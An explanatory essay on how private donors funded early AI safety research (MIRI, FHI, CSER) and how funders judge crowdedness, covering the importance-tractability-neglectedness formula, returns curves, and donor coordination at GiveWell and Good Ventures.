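# Philanthropic funding of AI safety research, and how donors judge whether a cause is crowded

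## The money behind AI safety before 2015, and what "crowded" means

AI safety research is technical and policy research that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the loss of human control over them. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an early overview by an American charity evaluator, lists typical technical projects: getting a system to learn what people value so that its goals need not be coded by hand, making its decisions easier to understand, and keeping its performance steady when conditions change. The field also covers legal and economic questions. Much of the worry behind this research is about a very capable machine with a badly specified goal. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed that worry at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one deliberately simple example, a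 machine designed to manage a factory turns the Earth and much else into paperclips.

A few private donors paid for a large share of the early AI safety research. Larger funders arrived from 2015 on, and each time one did, the other donors had to ask whether the cause still needed their money. Donors call this a question of *crowdedness*, meaning how much money and work already goes to a cause relative to what it can use well. People use the word for three different things, sometimes without noticing when they switch.

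### Why private donors paid first

*Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) explains why governments and insurers, which normally protect people against disasters, tend to neglect the rarest and worst ones. Berger was choosing causes for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He wrote that such catastrophes seem improbable, and that many of the people who would benefit from preventing them belong to future generations and cannot hold today's institutions to account. The benefits to living people are spread so widely that no group has a special reason to lobby for prevention. Philanthropists can wait longer for results than governments and insurers can.

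That explanation applies equally well to asteroids and pandemics, yet governments did spend money on those. By Berger's figures, NASA was tracking 93% of the nearby asteroids that could cause a global disaster if they hit, and the US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012. AI safety also lacked expert backing. Berger reported that most academic AI researchers did not see powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and GiveWell found that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject little attention before many prominent researchers signed an open letter about it in 2015. An official or research director who asked experts in 2013 would have heard few reasons to fund it.

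### Budgets and donors

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending on AI safety in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at two organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on mathematical theory. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, studied large questions about humanity's future, including AI. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014, according to its *2014 review* (2015). FHI's 2013 budget was about £700,000, which GiveWell gives as roughly $1 million.

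Those two sums total more than $1.75 million, partly because FHI also worked on subjects such as human enhancement, and partly because AI Impacts counted money spent, while MIRI's figure is money raised. The estimate leaves out computer scientists who worked on verification or control for reasons other than AI safety, though some of their results may prove relevant. Even a generous correction would leave the field tiny compared with related fields. Berger had the impression that American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other global catastrophic risk that drew more than single-digit millions.

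MIRI's income came from few people. The table combines figures from MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) and its review of the following year. The two periods overlap by two months, so adding the columns would count those months twice.

| Donor | March 2013 to February 2014 | January to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, developer of the Ripple and Stellar currency systems | $525,000, in cryptocurrency | about $105,000 |
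| Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal (in 2014 through the Thiel Foundation) | $250,000 | about $250,000, including $100,000 in matching funds |
| Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype | $100,000 | a share of $200,000 in matching funds, with Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall |

In the earlier period, these three men gave more than half of roughly $1.57 million in donations, and MIRI received no grants from institutions. Many of its larger donors had also found it the same way. When MIRI asked them, 21 of about 35 who answered said they had first come across it through the blog posts of its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

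MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 and Tallinn with $1,631,447 over the organization's whole history. These nearly equal totals are misleading for the early years, because Tallinn's includes later gifts and matching money. Thiel appears to have stopped giving in this area after 2015, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

FHI, by contrast, got more than 80% of its budget from industry and academic funders, through two large projects, its academic manager said in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Its one large private gift, from Alexander Tamas, paid for a fellowship for the AI researcher Daniel Dewey. But the institutional money came with conditions. Only Bostrom and Dewey could spend almost all their time on what they thought most important, and the institute highly valued its roughly £100,000 in unrestricted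 funds. Tallinn also gave £60,000 to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the centre then narrowly missed a large grant from the European Research Council.

These sums paid as much for *field-building* (the people, training and institutions that let a research field grow) as for results. MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and had four by March 2015. It spent most of its research effort in 2014 on recruitment, including a study guide for newcomers and a programme of local discussion groups.

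### Why Karnofsky declined to recommend MIRI's predecessor

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, looked at this small field and declined to recommend its main charity, the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). He took the subject seriously, and had already written about enormous risks from AI on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), but he doubted that the institute offered donors a strong opportunity. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gives his full reasons.

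The institute wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI that would show, before anyone switched on a machine far more intelligent than people, that the machine's goals agreed with human ones. Karnofsky thought such a theory would give little protection. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the argument, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

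Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. He used the word "tool" for software like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, while the user decides whether to follow it. An agent calculates the best action and then carries it out. He argued that a very capable tool would be extraordinarily useful and much less dangerous than an agent, yet the institute assumed that advanced AI would take the form of agents. Finally, because so much could change before advanced AI existed, he gave odds of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking irrelevant or meaningless.

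Some defenders answered the tool argument by saying that people in a race for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too. His reply doesn't address careful developers who want a machine to act because acting is useful, and who would still need a theory of safe agents. The objection about timing is harder to dismiss. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn proposed work on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down a misbehaving system, but conceded that nobody could estimate their value exactly so far in advance. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue.

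Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself. He saw few publications per person, few tests of the staff's claim to unusual rationality, and no impressive endorsements. He did not count Thiel's money as an endorsement because he could find no public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views. A theft in 2009 had also cost the institute $118,803, in a year when its budget was $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and said the complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had failed to answer in clear writing.

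Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met relied mainly on another argument, that the stakes justified a gift even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this as a form of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which someone promises a payoff so vast that no doubt about the promise can outweigh it. He also rejected the idea that a group deserved money because nobody else worked on its cause. He advised donors who cared about extinction risks to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor names a recipient, and to wait. He thought withholding money would probably serve MIRI's mission better than giving it, because it would push MIRI to improve.

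By 2014 Karnofsky was more enthusiastic about the cause than Berger, as Karnofsky explained in a note inside Berger's post. He wanted well-resourced, full-time efforts with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, but as far as he could tell there were none. He didn't dispute the claim that the cause was empty, but he had trouble finding anything in it to fund.

### How donors compare causes and gifts

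Berger compared causes by importance, crowdedness and tractability. Donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, usually replace crowdedness with its opposite, *neglectedness*.

A problem's *importance* depends on how many beings it affects and how badly, so a pandemic is more important than a local flood. *Tractability* is how far work can reduce the problem. Large volcanic eruptions score poorly because nobody can prevent them. A problem is *neglected* if it gets little money and work relative to what it could use, as AI safety did in 2014, when two small institutes did nearly all the work on it. Some donors use a formula that multiplies the three, though few put real numbers into it.

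*Effective Altruism*, an essay in the newsletter *Thing of Things*, defines neglectedness differently, as the good that one more person or gift would do. This is close to what economists call *marginal value*, the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar. If a rich charity has already paid for its medical research, an extra gift may buy only new office chairs.

Extra money often does more good where spending is low, because charity managers tend to pay for the essentials first. The essay lists exceptions: some managers cut the essentials first, some work has fixed costs that a small charity cannot cover, and a very young cause may have no organisation able to take the money. Fixed costs were a problem for CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that a single postdoctoral researcher would make a weak test of the centre, and wanted a full-time coordinator and at least a couple of researchers.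 If he was right, a larger gift would have done more good per pound than a small one.

*Room for more funding* is how much more money an organisation or field could use well, beyond what others will give it. Beckstead asked what FHI would do with successively larger sums. With about $100,000, it would have added to its reserves and paid for thesis prizes; with $1 million, it would have hired core staff and extended researchers' contracts; with $5 million, it might have started a joint programme with CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected that if about £2 million arrived at short notice, the supply of good candidates would become a tighter limit than money, though he believed a more systematic search would find them.

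The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the gift, including what other donors would have done. FHI once had four strong applicants for a post and money for one. A couple of months later, another valuable project hired one of the three FHI had turned away, and after a year FHI hired another. Money to hire all three at the start would have added a few years of research, many fewer than the years of salary it paid for.

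The same calculation should include how other donors will react. A gift may lead them to give less to the same recipient, which is called *displacement*. For example, a foundation might see that a charity's funding gap has closed and give elsewhere. A gift can also attract money. One foundation that typically paid half the cost of a project had shown interest in CSER, so private donations towards the other half might have secured the foundation's grant. In *regranting*, a donor gives to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients, so the intermediary has to make these judgements.

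### Three meanings of "crowded"

Someone who calls a cause crowded may mean that donors and governments already spend a lot on it. This is the easiest claim to check, but the answer depends on whose money counts. Berger thought biosecurity was not very crowded despite the federal government's $5 billion, because almost no foundations worked on it and a philanthropist might influence how the government spent its much larger sum. Parts of a well-funded cause can also lack money. *Effective Altruism* puts climate-related spending in 2020 at about $600 billion and still argues that particular climate programmes are underfunded.

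"Crowded" may instead mean that few good projects lack money. Whether a cause is crowded in this sense depends on the donor's *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar at which the donor still makes a grant. A donor with a low bar can find a dozen projects worth funding in a list where a stricter donor finds none, even if both read every proposal carefully.

"Crowded" may also mean that one more donor would make little difference. To know that, a donor has to predict what the other donors will do.

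A hypothetical case shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose groups in a field spend a total of $2 million a year, and a careful reviewer finds ten more good projects that need $300,000 each. One foundation has the money and has decided to fund all ten in December. Spending is low and $3 million of good work has no funding yet, so the field is not crowded by the first two meanings. But if a new donor pays for one of the projects in June, the gift is worth only a six-month earlier start plus whatever the foundation does with the $300,000 it saves. Without the foundation, the project would depend entirely on the new donor, even though the field's spending and the list of projects would be the same.

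Now suppose the reviewer reads the ten proposals and finds none of them good. The field still spends only $2 million, but donors have nothing good to fund. Karnofsky saw the Singularity Institute's area of philanthropy roughly this way in 2012. It would be odd to call such a field "crowded". It needs people who can start better organisations, and a donor who gives at once because spending is low will probably be disappointed.

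## The neglectedness formula and where it fails

A donor who knows that a cause gets little money still has to estimate what the next dollar would do there. Some donors do this by multiplying the cause's importance, tractability and neglectedness. The most explicit version of this formula is in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do a lot of good. 80,000 Hours credits the original framework to the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

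### How the formula works

The donor wants to know the good done per extra dollar, which is hard to estimate in one go, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three fractions. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, an essay that restates the method in the language of economics, gives them in nearly this form:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

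The left fraction is importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale. The middle fraction, *solvability*, is a version of tractability, and the right fraction is neglectedness. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of the first fraction and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" also cancels, leaving good done divided by extra dollars.

Neglectedness is the simplest of the three and involves no judgement about the quality of the work. If a field spends R dollars a year, one more dollar raises its spending by a fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is 1/R, or 100/R as a percentage.

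In the early field of AI safety, for example, MIRI's contributions in 2014 and FHI's budget for 2013 add up to about $2.24 million, so a gift of $22,400 would have raised the field's spending by 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that solving the whole problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, or 10 per percentage point, and that 1% more spending would solve 0.02% of the problem. The gift would then do 0.2 units of good, or about 9 units per million dollars.

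Because the middle terms cancel, the formula is true whatever the facts are. The number of dentists in Ohio would cancel just as well if a donor put it in both places. Some critics therefore call the formula empty, because anyone who knows all three factors already knows the good done per dollar and has no need to split it up. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, makes the related point that under idealised definitions, multiplying the factors gives the expected value exactly, but the factors are then no longer rules of thumb, and people probably don't apply them that way.

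The usual defence of the formula is that its three parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Few people have any intuition about how much good $1,000 would do in AI safety. They may find it easier to say how good it would be to solve the problem, how much is being spent, and how far twice the money would get. 80,000 Hours defines solvability as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. It previously scored solvability qualitatively, but a label like "fairly tractable" has no units to cancel. The question about doubling is still very hard, because answering it for AI safety requires some idea of what solving the whole problem would cost, which nobody knows.

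### Logarithmic returns and the early field

80,000 Hours thinks that returns to a cause most likely diminish logarithmically. If V is the good that a field does in a year and R is its spending, then V = k ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm and k varies by cause. Every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, about 0.69k. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, k/R. This is the three-factor formula with importance and solvability combined into k.

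Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for research of unknown difficulty. Suppose a crucial safety problem will take between $10 million and $10 billion to solve, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each of the three tenfold ranges between those figures. Raising total spending from $10 million to $100 million gives a one-in-three chance of solving the problem. Raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion gives the same chance but costs a hundred times as much.

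If a new donor adds $2 million a year to the early field, R rises from $2.24 million to $4.24 million. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value of a dollar falls to 2.24/4.24, or 53% of its old level. That figure applies to the next dollar given after the donor's $2 million. The dollars within the gift do, on average, about 71% as much good as the first one.

The drop in marginal value depends heavily on the returns curve. If the good done grows with the square root of spending, marginal value varies as 1/√R and falls only to 73% of its earlier level. Neglectedness still falls to 53%, because it is 1/R whatever the curve. Solvability rises by 38%, since a 1% increase in spending is now a larger sum of money and solves more of the problem. A donor who updates the spending figure but leaves solvability unchanged is assuming logarithmic returns, perhaps without noticing.

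80,000 Hours converts each factor into points, so that people can add scores instead of multiplying very large and very small numbers. Two points represent a tenfold difference. A problem with annual spending of $1 million gets 10 points for neglectedness, one with $10 million gets 8, and so on down to zero at $100 billion. The early field scores about 9.3 before the new donor arrives and about 8.7 afterwards. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call and has reasonable confidence only in gaps of four or more. For the field to lose four points on neglectedness, annual spending would have had to grow from $2.24 million to $224 million.

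So even if returns are exactly logarithmic, the score is too coarse to help donors in this field decide whether to keep giving after one new funder had doubled the budget, because a doubling barely changes the score.

### From past spending to the next dollar

Oesterheld adds that a cause may also be neglected because a particular donor cares about it much more than society does. The reference entry *Neglectedness* defines the word by total spending. Total spending and the difference in concern are both easier to measure than whether promising work is waiting for money, but they matter only as clues to whether it is.

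Estimating the value of the next dollar from past spending requires a curve that relates the two, and Oesterheld argues that these curves can differ in both scale and shape. For example, two fields that differ in scale might each receive $10 million a year, when one has $5 million worth of good projects and the other has $500 million worth. They are equally neglected, but half the first field's budget would cover all its good projects, while the second field's budget covers only a small fraction of them.

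80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by annual spending, but research results from earlier years remain useful. A field that has spent $2 million a year for twenty years has probably answered more of its easy questions than one that first reached $2 million a year last spring, yet 1/R is the same for both.

The usual argument for neglected causes also has a gap, because diminishing returns within a cause don't show that its next dollar does less good than the next dollar elsewhere. The argument is that people take the best opportunities first, so money does less good as it accumulates, and donors should therefore prefer causes with less of it. But diminishing returns mean only that a cause's next dollar does less than its earlier dollars did. For example, if two causes have logarithmic returns, the good done by the next dollar in each is proportional to a constant, k, divided by current spending.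 If one has k = 10 and spending of $5 million, and the other has k = 1 and spending of $1 million, the first is five times as crowded, but its next dollar does twice as much good (10/5 against 1/1).

The formula allows for this, because k contains importance and solvability. In practice, though, other donors may know more about k than the person doing the scoring. In an extreme case, all the other donors are well informed, share the same values and move their money to wherever it does the most good, until the next dollar does equally well in every cause they fund. Spending then doesn't show which funded cause is better, and the donors probably looked at and rejected any cause that has no money.

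Real donors are far from perfect, but the problem can still arise. If two causes look equally important and solvable and one gets ten times the money, the funders of the better-funded one may have seen something the newcomer missed. 80,000 Hours accepts the point and says neglectedness is a good proxy only where others neglect a cause for bad reasons. It thinks this happens a lot, because society is far from efficient at doing good. One common bad reason is that most people put little value on the beneficiaries. 80,000 Hours links to an argument that someone who cares about a problem X times as much as the average person should expect X times the impact from working on it, judged by their own values.

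AI safety was neglected before 2015 for mixed reasons. One was the political weakness of future generations, which has nothing to do with the quality of the research, so a donor who cared about those generations could disregard it. Another was the doubts of AI researchers, which are harder to interpret because many of them had probably never considered the subject closely. Karnofsky had considered it closely, so his refusal reflected a judgement about the work available to fund, and another donor had good reason to read his objections before treating the small budget as an opportunity.

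### Start-up costs

Everything so far has assumed that each dollar does less good than the one before it. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes cases where the next dollar may do more good. He had come across problems that seemingly nobody was working on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first he counted this as an advantage. Then he considered that someone would have to build up the knowledge from scratch and probably found an organisation in which every employee was a beginner with no mentors. They would also need support from people who had never heard of the problem. By contrast, a donor who wanted to fund a suicide hotline could just pay an existing one.

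Šimčikas calls this a minor argument against starting on a new cause, and thinks that what people learn by trying may outweigh it. The same argument also favours neglected causes. A new field whose first steps achieve nothing visible may still be promising, because its benefits would come only after someone had paid the start-up costs.

The size of the gift matters here, but the formula hides this. Say a new research group needs $400,000 for premises, recruitment and a director before it can do any research. A gift of $200,000 buys no research at all. A gift of $1 million buys $600,000 worth, and a second million buys a full million's worth. A reader of Šimčikas's essay suggested replacing "extra dollars" in the formula with the amount the donor plans to invest. This would help a foundation that can pay the whole start-up cost. A small donor could also see from it why spreading $50,000 across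 ten brand-new causes is a bad idea.

In a more general critique of the framework, Feng argues that neglectedness should work for separate projects whose benefits simply add up, such as handing out bed nets against malaria. It works badly where each project makes the others more valuable, where nothing happens until someone has paid a large fixed cost, or where people get better with practice. Feng thinks that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

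The claim about most cases goes well beyond Feng's evidence, which is mainly two examples, solar power and alternatives to meat. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, which still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that further investment lowers costs and builds up supporting industries. It may well do so, but a donor cares about the effect of a particular gift. If costs fall by a fixed percentage each time output doubles, a million dollars does less to bring the next doubling closer as the industry grows, which is the pattern 1/R is meant to capture.

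S-shaped returns are more plausible for a tiny field than a giant one. 80,000 Hours concedes that increasing returns might occur at very small scales, but says they are more likely within a single organisation than across a whole problem. In 2014 that distinction hardly mattered for AI safety, because two organisations did nearly all the work.

An S-shaped curve can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose the good done is proportional to R²/(R² + 100), where R is annual funding in millions of dollars, so that the field reaches half of its maximum at $10 million a year. The numbers are arbitrary, but the shape is the one Feng describes. On this curve, the same gift of $2 million a year raises the value of the next dollar by half.

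| How the good done grows with spending | Value of the next dollar after spending rises from $2.24 million to $4.24 million, as a share of its old level |
|---|---|
| In proportion to spending | 100% |
| With the logarithm of spending | 53% |
| With the square root of spending | 73% |
| Along the S-shaped curve above | 150% |

On the S-shaped curve, the next dollar is worth more than it was at the start until spending reaches about $12 million a year. A donor who followed the logarithmic rule would have become less interested in the field while it was becoming a better place to give. The spending figures are the same in every row, so they can't be used to tell which row is right. The donor would also have to know something about the field itself, such as whether new groups were still hiring their first staff.

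Some critics think safety research has an even sharper threshold. A proof that a machine's goals are safe might be useless until it is complete, just as a campaign for a new law achieves little until it has a majority. "Good done per % of the problem solved" would then be close to zero for most of the work and enormous at the end. 80,000 Hours handles such cases with expected value, scoring a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in it. This removes the threshold, since early work can count for making eventual success more likely. Donors still have to guess how the chance of success rises with spending, and it could easily follow an S-shaped curve.

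### Money and people

All of these curves treat resources as a single quantity. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* treats a field more like a factory that combines different inputs. If a field has plenty of money but few skilled people, calling it "somewhat neglected" hides from donors that it badly needs people and may have little use for more money.

In a simple model, a field's output is the square root of its money multiplied by the square root of its number of researchers. If money rises from $2.24 million to $4.24 million and the number of researchers stays the same, the value of an extra dollar falls to 73% of its old level, as in the square-root case above, while the value of an extra researcher rises by 38%. If the number of researchers grows in the same proportion as the money, the value of an extra dollar doesn't fall.

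On this model, whether new money crowds a field depends largely on how quickly the field can find people. Ó hÉigeartaigh had this concern about a sudden large gift to FHI. Feng similarly suggests that a shortage of qualified researchers may hold back progress in AI safety as a whole more than a shortage of capital. But donors can also pay to train researchers, so money for field-building may remain valuable after money for salaries no longer is.

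### Founders Pledge's alternative

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, proposed a version of the formula that gives neglectedness a smaller role. Its researchers defined tractability as the share of a problem that an extra dollar would solve. Under this definition, importance multiplied by tractability already gives the good done per dollar, and neglectedness is one of several things that affect tractability.

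They explained it with a graph of good done against resources. Importance is the curve's maximum height, and neglectedness is how far along the resources axis the cause already is. Everything else that affects tractability, such as political opposition or the need to coordinate many people, determines how steep the curve is. The donor first ranks causes by importance relative to current spending. The donor then compares how hard the problems would be if they all had the same funding, and judges whether the differences are big enough to change the ranking.

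This doesn't produce a neat total score, which Founders Pledge's researchers considered appropriate because people turn to the framework when they know too little for a precise answer. They also admitted that it still relies on diminishing returns. Others made the more practical objection that a donor who knows a field has two small institutes can't easily imagine how hard its problems would be with the budget of cancer research. It may be simpler to estimate tractability directly and treat current spending as one piece of evidence, giving it less weight where start-up costs are high. This seems better for the early field of AI safety, because its small budget was one of the main reasons useful work was hard to start.

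### Where one cause ends and another begins

Any figure for R requires a decision about what to count. AI safety in 2014 looks tiny compared with AI research as a whole, which universities and technology companies funded on a far larger scale, but large compared with one of its own subfields, such as making a system's decisions easier to understand. If k stays the same, the early field's next dollar is worth 28% more under AI Impacts' lower estimate of $1.75 million than under the $2.24 million figure. If someone also counted $100 million of research on software verification and control, an extra $2 million a year would reduce marginal value by only 2%, instead of by nearly half.

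80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health, partly because it really is an unusually promising part of global health. But a motivated person can also make a problem look better or worse by redefining it. In an extreme case, someone could define a cause as helping one particular poor person who receives no aid. Spending on that cause is zero, so its neglectedness is infinite, even though helping this person does no more good than helping the neighbours. 80,000 Hours avoids infinite scores by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise, but that assumption would be absurd for a problem defined as one person.

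The better remedy is to define the field the same way for every factor. If the early field were divided into ten equal subfields with $224,000 each, each would be ten times as neglected as the whole, but solving it would do a tenth as much good, so the product would be unchanged. An enthusiast for one subfield can make it look ten times better than the whole field by wrongly combining its small budget with the importance of AI safety as a whole.

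This remedy assumes that someone can say how much of the problem each subfield accounts for, but nobody could do this for AI safety. The subfields also depend on each other. A way of teaching a machine what people value may be of little use without a way to check what it has learned, so the benefits of solving each one separately don't add up to the benefit of solving them all.

Work on neighbouring problems also makes it harder to decide what counts as effort on a cause. 80,000 Hours usually counts only work by people who are trying to solve the problem, and lowers its estimate of solvability if others have been making progress by accident. Its example is ageing. Few people work directly on preventing it, but most of the progress has probably come from ordinary biomedical research. The same adjustment applies to AI safety, because engineers who want a commercial product to be reliable may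 solve some problems that safety researchers would otherwise have worked on. A donor who counts only the small direct budget, without this adjustment, will overestimate what a gift can do.

The calculation should also include future spending that will reach the same projects. 80,000 Hours has no general method for this, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. In a field with a few large donors, one donor's decision could make this year's R a very poor guide to next year's.

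### Using it as a first filter

Defenders of neglectedness can accept much of this criticism and still use the measure. Spending is one of the few facts an outsider can look up about an unfamiliar cause in an afternoon, and it often differs enormously between causes. 80,000 Hours compares about $300 billion a year for global health with under $100 million for efforts against factory farming, a gap of at least 3,000 times. Even if marginal value falls only with the square root of spending, it would still differ by about fifty times. Importance or solvability could reverse the order, but someone with a week to choose among a thousand causes can use spending to decide where to look first. In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, its current introduction for general readers, 80,000 Hours still asks people to compare problems using three simple questions.

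The filter does harm when people treat its result as the decision. They can ignore a good project because its field as a whole isn't neglected, although large fields often contain neglected areas, or they can fund a weak organisation because nobody else will. Both errors are easy to avoid once there is a particular project to examine. Someone who knows what a bed net costs and how many deaths bed nets prevent doesn't need to know the total spent on malaria. 80,000 Hours agrees that it is sensible to estimate cost-effectiveness directly where the data exist, and says that it doesn't simply follow its own scores.

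It also says that such estimates are extremely hard for political advocacy and original research. AI safety consists largely of those two. But a donor can assess proposals without estimating lives saved per dollar, by asking whether the applicants can do the work, what they would do with another $100,000, and which proposals would go ahead without the grant. The answers show the value of the next dollar much more directly than the field's total budget does. Open Philanthropy asked similar questions in 2015, when it read the proposals competing for a new donor's money before deciding whether to add its own.

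Once a donor can read proposals, neglectedness should count for very little, particularly if the field's budget has changed by a factor of two or three rather than a hundred. But a reviewer can judge only the projects that people have proposed. In a field that hasn't yet paid its start-up costs, the best use of money may be an organisation that nobody has founded, and a reviewer won't learn much about its prospects from weak applications.

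## What a gift changes when other donors respond

A donor who reads a good proposal learns what the applicants would do with more money, but still has to work out whether someone else would have provided it anyway. Suppose a charity needs $5 million next year, and a large funder has decided to fill whatever gap remains in December. If a small donor gives $1 million in June, the large funder pays $4 million instead of $5 million, and the charity still spends $5 million. The small donor's gift is therefore worth whatever the large funder does with the $1 million it saves.

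A gift that frees another funder's money could still achieve a lot. If that funder's next grant is almost as good as this one, very little is lost. But a donor who cares only about AI safety may have achieved almost nothing by their own standards if their gift frees a general-purpose foundation to buy more bed nets, even though the nets save lives.

Displacement can also be partial. If the funder cuts its grant by 60 cents for every dollar the small donor gives, the charity gains $400,000 and the funder has $600,000 for something else. Let d be the fraction of the gift that the funder offsets, a the good that a dollar does at the charity, and b the good that it does in the funder's next-best use, all judged by the small donor's values. Then:

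good done per dollar given = (1 − d) × a + d × b

If a = 10 and b = 6, the gift does 10 units of good per dollar when the funder offsets none of it, 7.6 when the funder offsets 60% (d = 60%), and 6 when the funder offsets all of it. A small donor with another option worth 7 units per dollar does more good by giving to this charity only if d is below 75%.

The problem is harder when nobody has promised to fill the gap. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $5 million. Both like this charity best, but they disagree about second choices. Funding the charity in full is worth 10 to each of them. Each donor's second choice is worth 6 to that donor and 2 to the other.

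| What they do | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays for the charity, Bob funds his second choice | 12 | 16 |
| Bob pays for the charity, Alice funds her second choice | 16 | 12 |
| Each pays half and gives the rest to a second choice | 14 | 14 |
| Both hold back and fund their second choices | 8 | 8 |

Each donor does best by waiting for the other to fund their shared favourite charity. If both wait too long, it gets nothing, an outcome that Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* also describes. They are in conflict only because their second choices differ. If they agreed on those too, it wouldn't matter which of them paid.

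### GiveWell and the giver's dilemma

When two donors want to fund the same charity, either one has a reason to give nothing after learning that the other will pay, so both have a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell had this problem because it advised many individual donors and also Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which expected to give GiveWell's top charities slightly more than all the individuals combined. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) considers two such donors, and its preferred solution is for them to be honest and pay half each. A reader, Michelle Hutchinson, suggested that one donor should pay in full while the two of them looked together for the best use of the other's money. This could produce better choices, but only if the donors had similar values, which she admitted was a strong assumption.

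Good Ventures announced its grants before individuals made their December gifts. If it had waited and then topped up each charity to GiveWell's target, an individual's choice between two charities would have made no difference to either. GiveWell also decided not to publish frequent updates on how much each charity had received, because donors might use them to offset each other's gifts, but it planned to post a notice once a charity seemed sure to receive as much as it could use well.

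A harder case came up when a donor told GiveWell privately about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million well, while the donor would have gone up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had responded by recommending $1 million less from others, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, the same as without the gift. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had finished giving, SCI would have received $7.3 million. They agreed on a target halfway between those two totals, $6.8 million, so the gift added about $500,000 to SCI's budget. That was about $500,000 less than it would have added if the donor had kept quiet, but if GiveWell had offset the whole gift, it would have added nothing, and other donors would have learned not to disclose their plans.

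A year later the charities had much more room for funding, and Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to over $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies: "funging" (from "fungible"), in which the large funder fills whatever gap others leave; matching individuals' gifts; and "splitting", in which the large funder pays a fixed share of the gap whatever others do. The table applies them to the charity that needs $5 million.

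| Large funder's policy | Charity's total if small donors give $1 million | If they give $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Funging | $5 million | $5 million |
| Matching, dollar for dollar | $2 million | $4 million |
| Splitting, with a share of half | $3.5 million | $4.5 million |

The small donors' second million adds $1 million to the charity's budget under splitting, nothing under funging, and $2 million under matching. But only funging reliably fills the funding gap, and matching lets small donors decide how much the large funder spends and where.

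GiveWell chose splitting, except for the $24.9 million of gaps it considered most valuable. It wanted Good Ventures to fill those completely, regardless of the effect on other donors' incentives. The total it recommended, about $44.4 million, was half of the gaps that looked significantly better than cash transfers to very poor people and suited individual donors. It chose 50% partly because basing the figure on forecasts of individual giving would have been another form of funging. The policy lasted one year. From 2016, Good Ventures followed a budget that no longer depended on the size of the gaps. Funders of AI safety later tried other rules, including caps on one funder's share of a budget and an algorithm for dividing money.

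Splitting deliberately leaves good work unfunded. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected that GiveWell was treating other donors as adversaries before any of them had acted that way. He also thought Good Ventures' fair share should be larger because it was so much richer than the other donors. In *GiveWell*, a case study in several parts, he added that splitting makes sense only on very pessimistic assumptions about how well effective altruists can cooperate, and that nobody seemed to have tested those assumptions seriously. GiveWell worried that if Good Ventures filled every gap, it would have to stop recommending the charities to individuals, who were about to give those charities tens of millions of dollars. If those individuals would have found something nearly as good to fund instead, Good Ventures should have filled the gaps.

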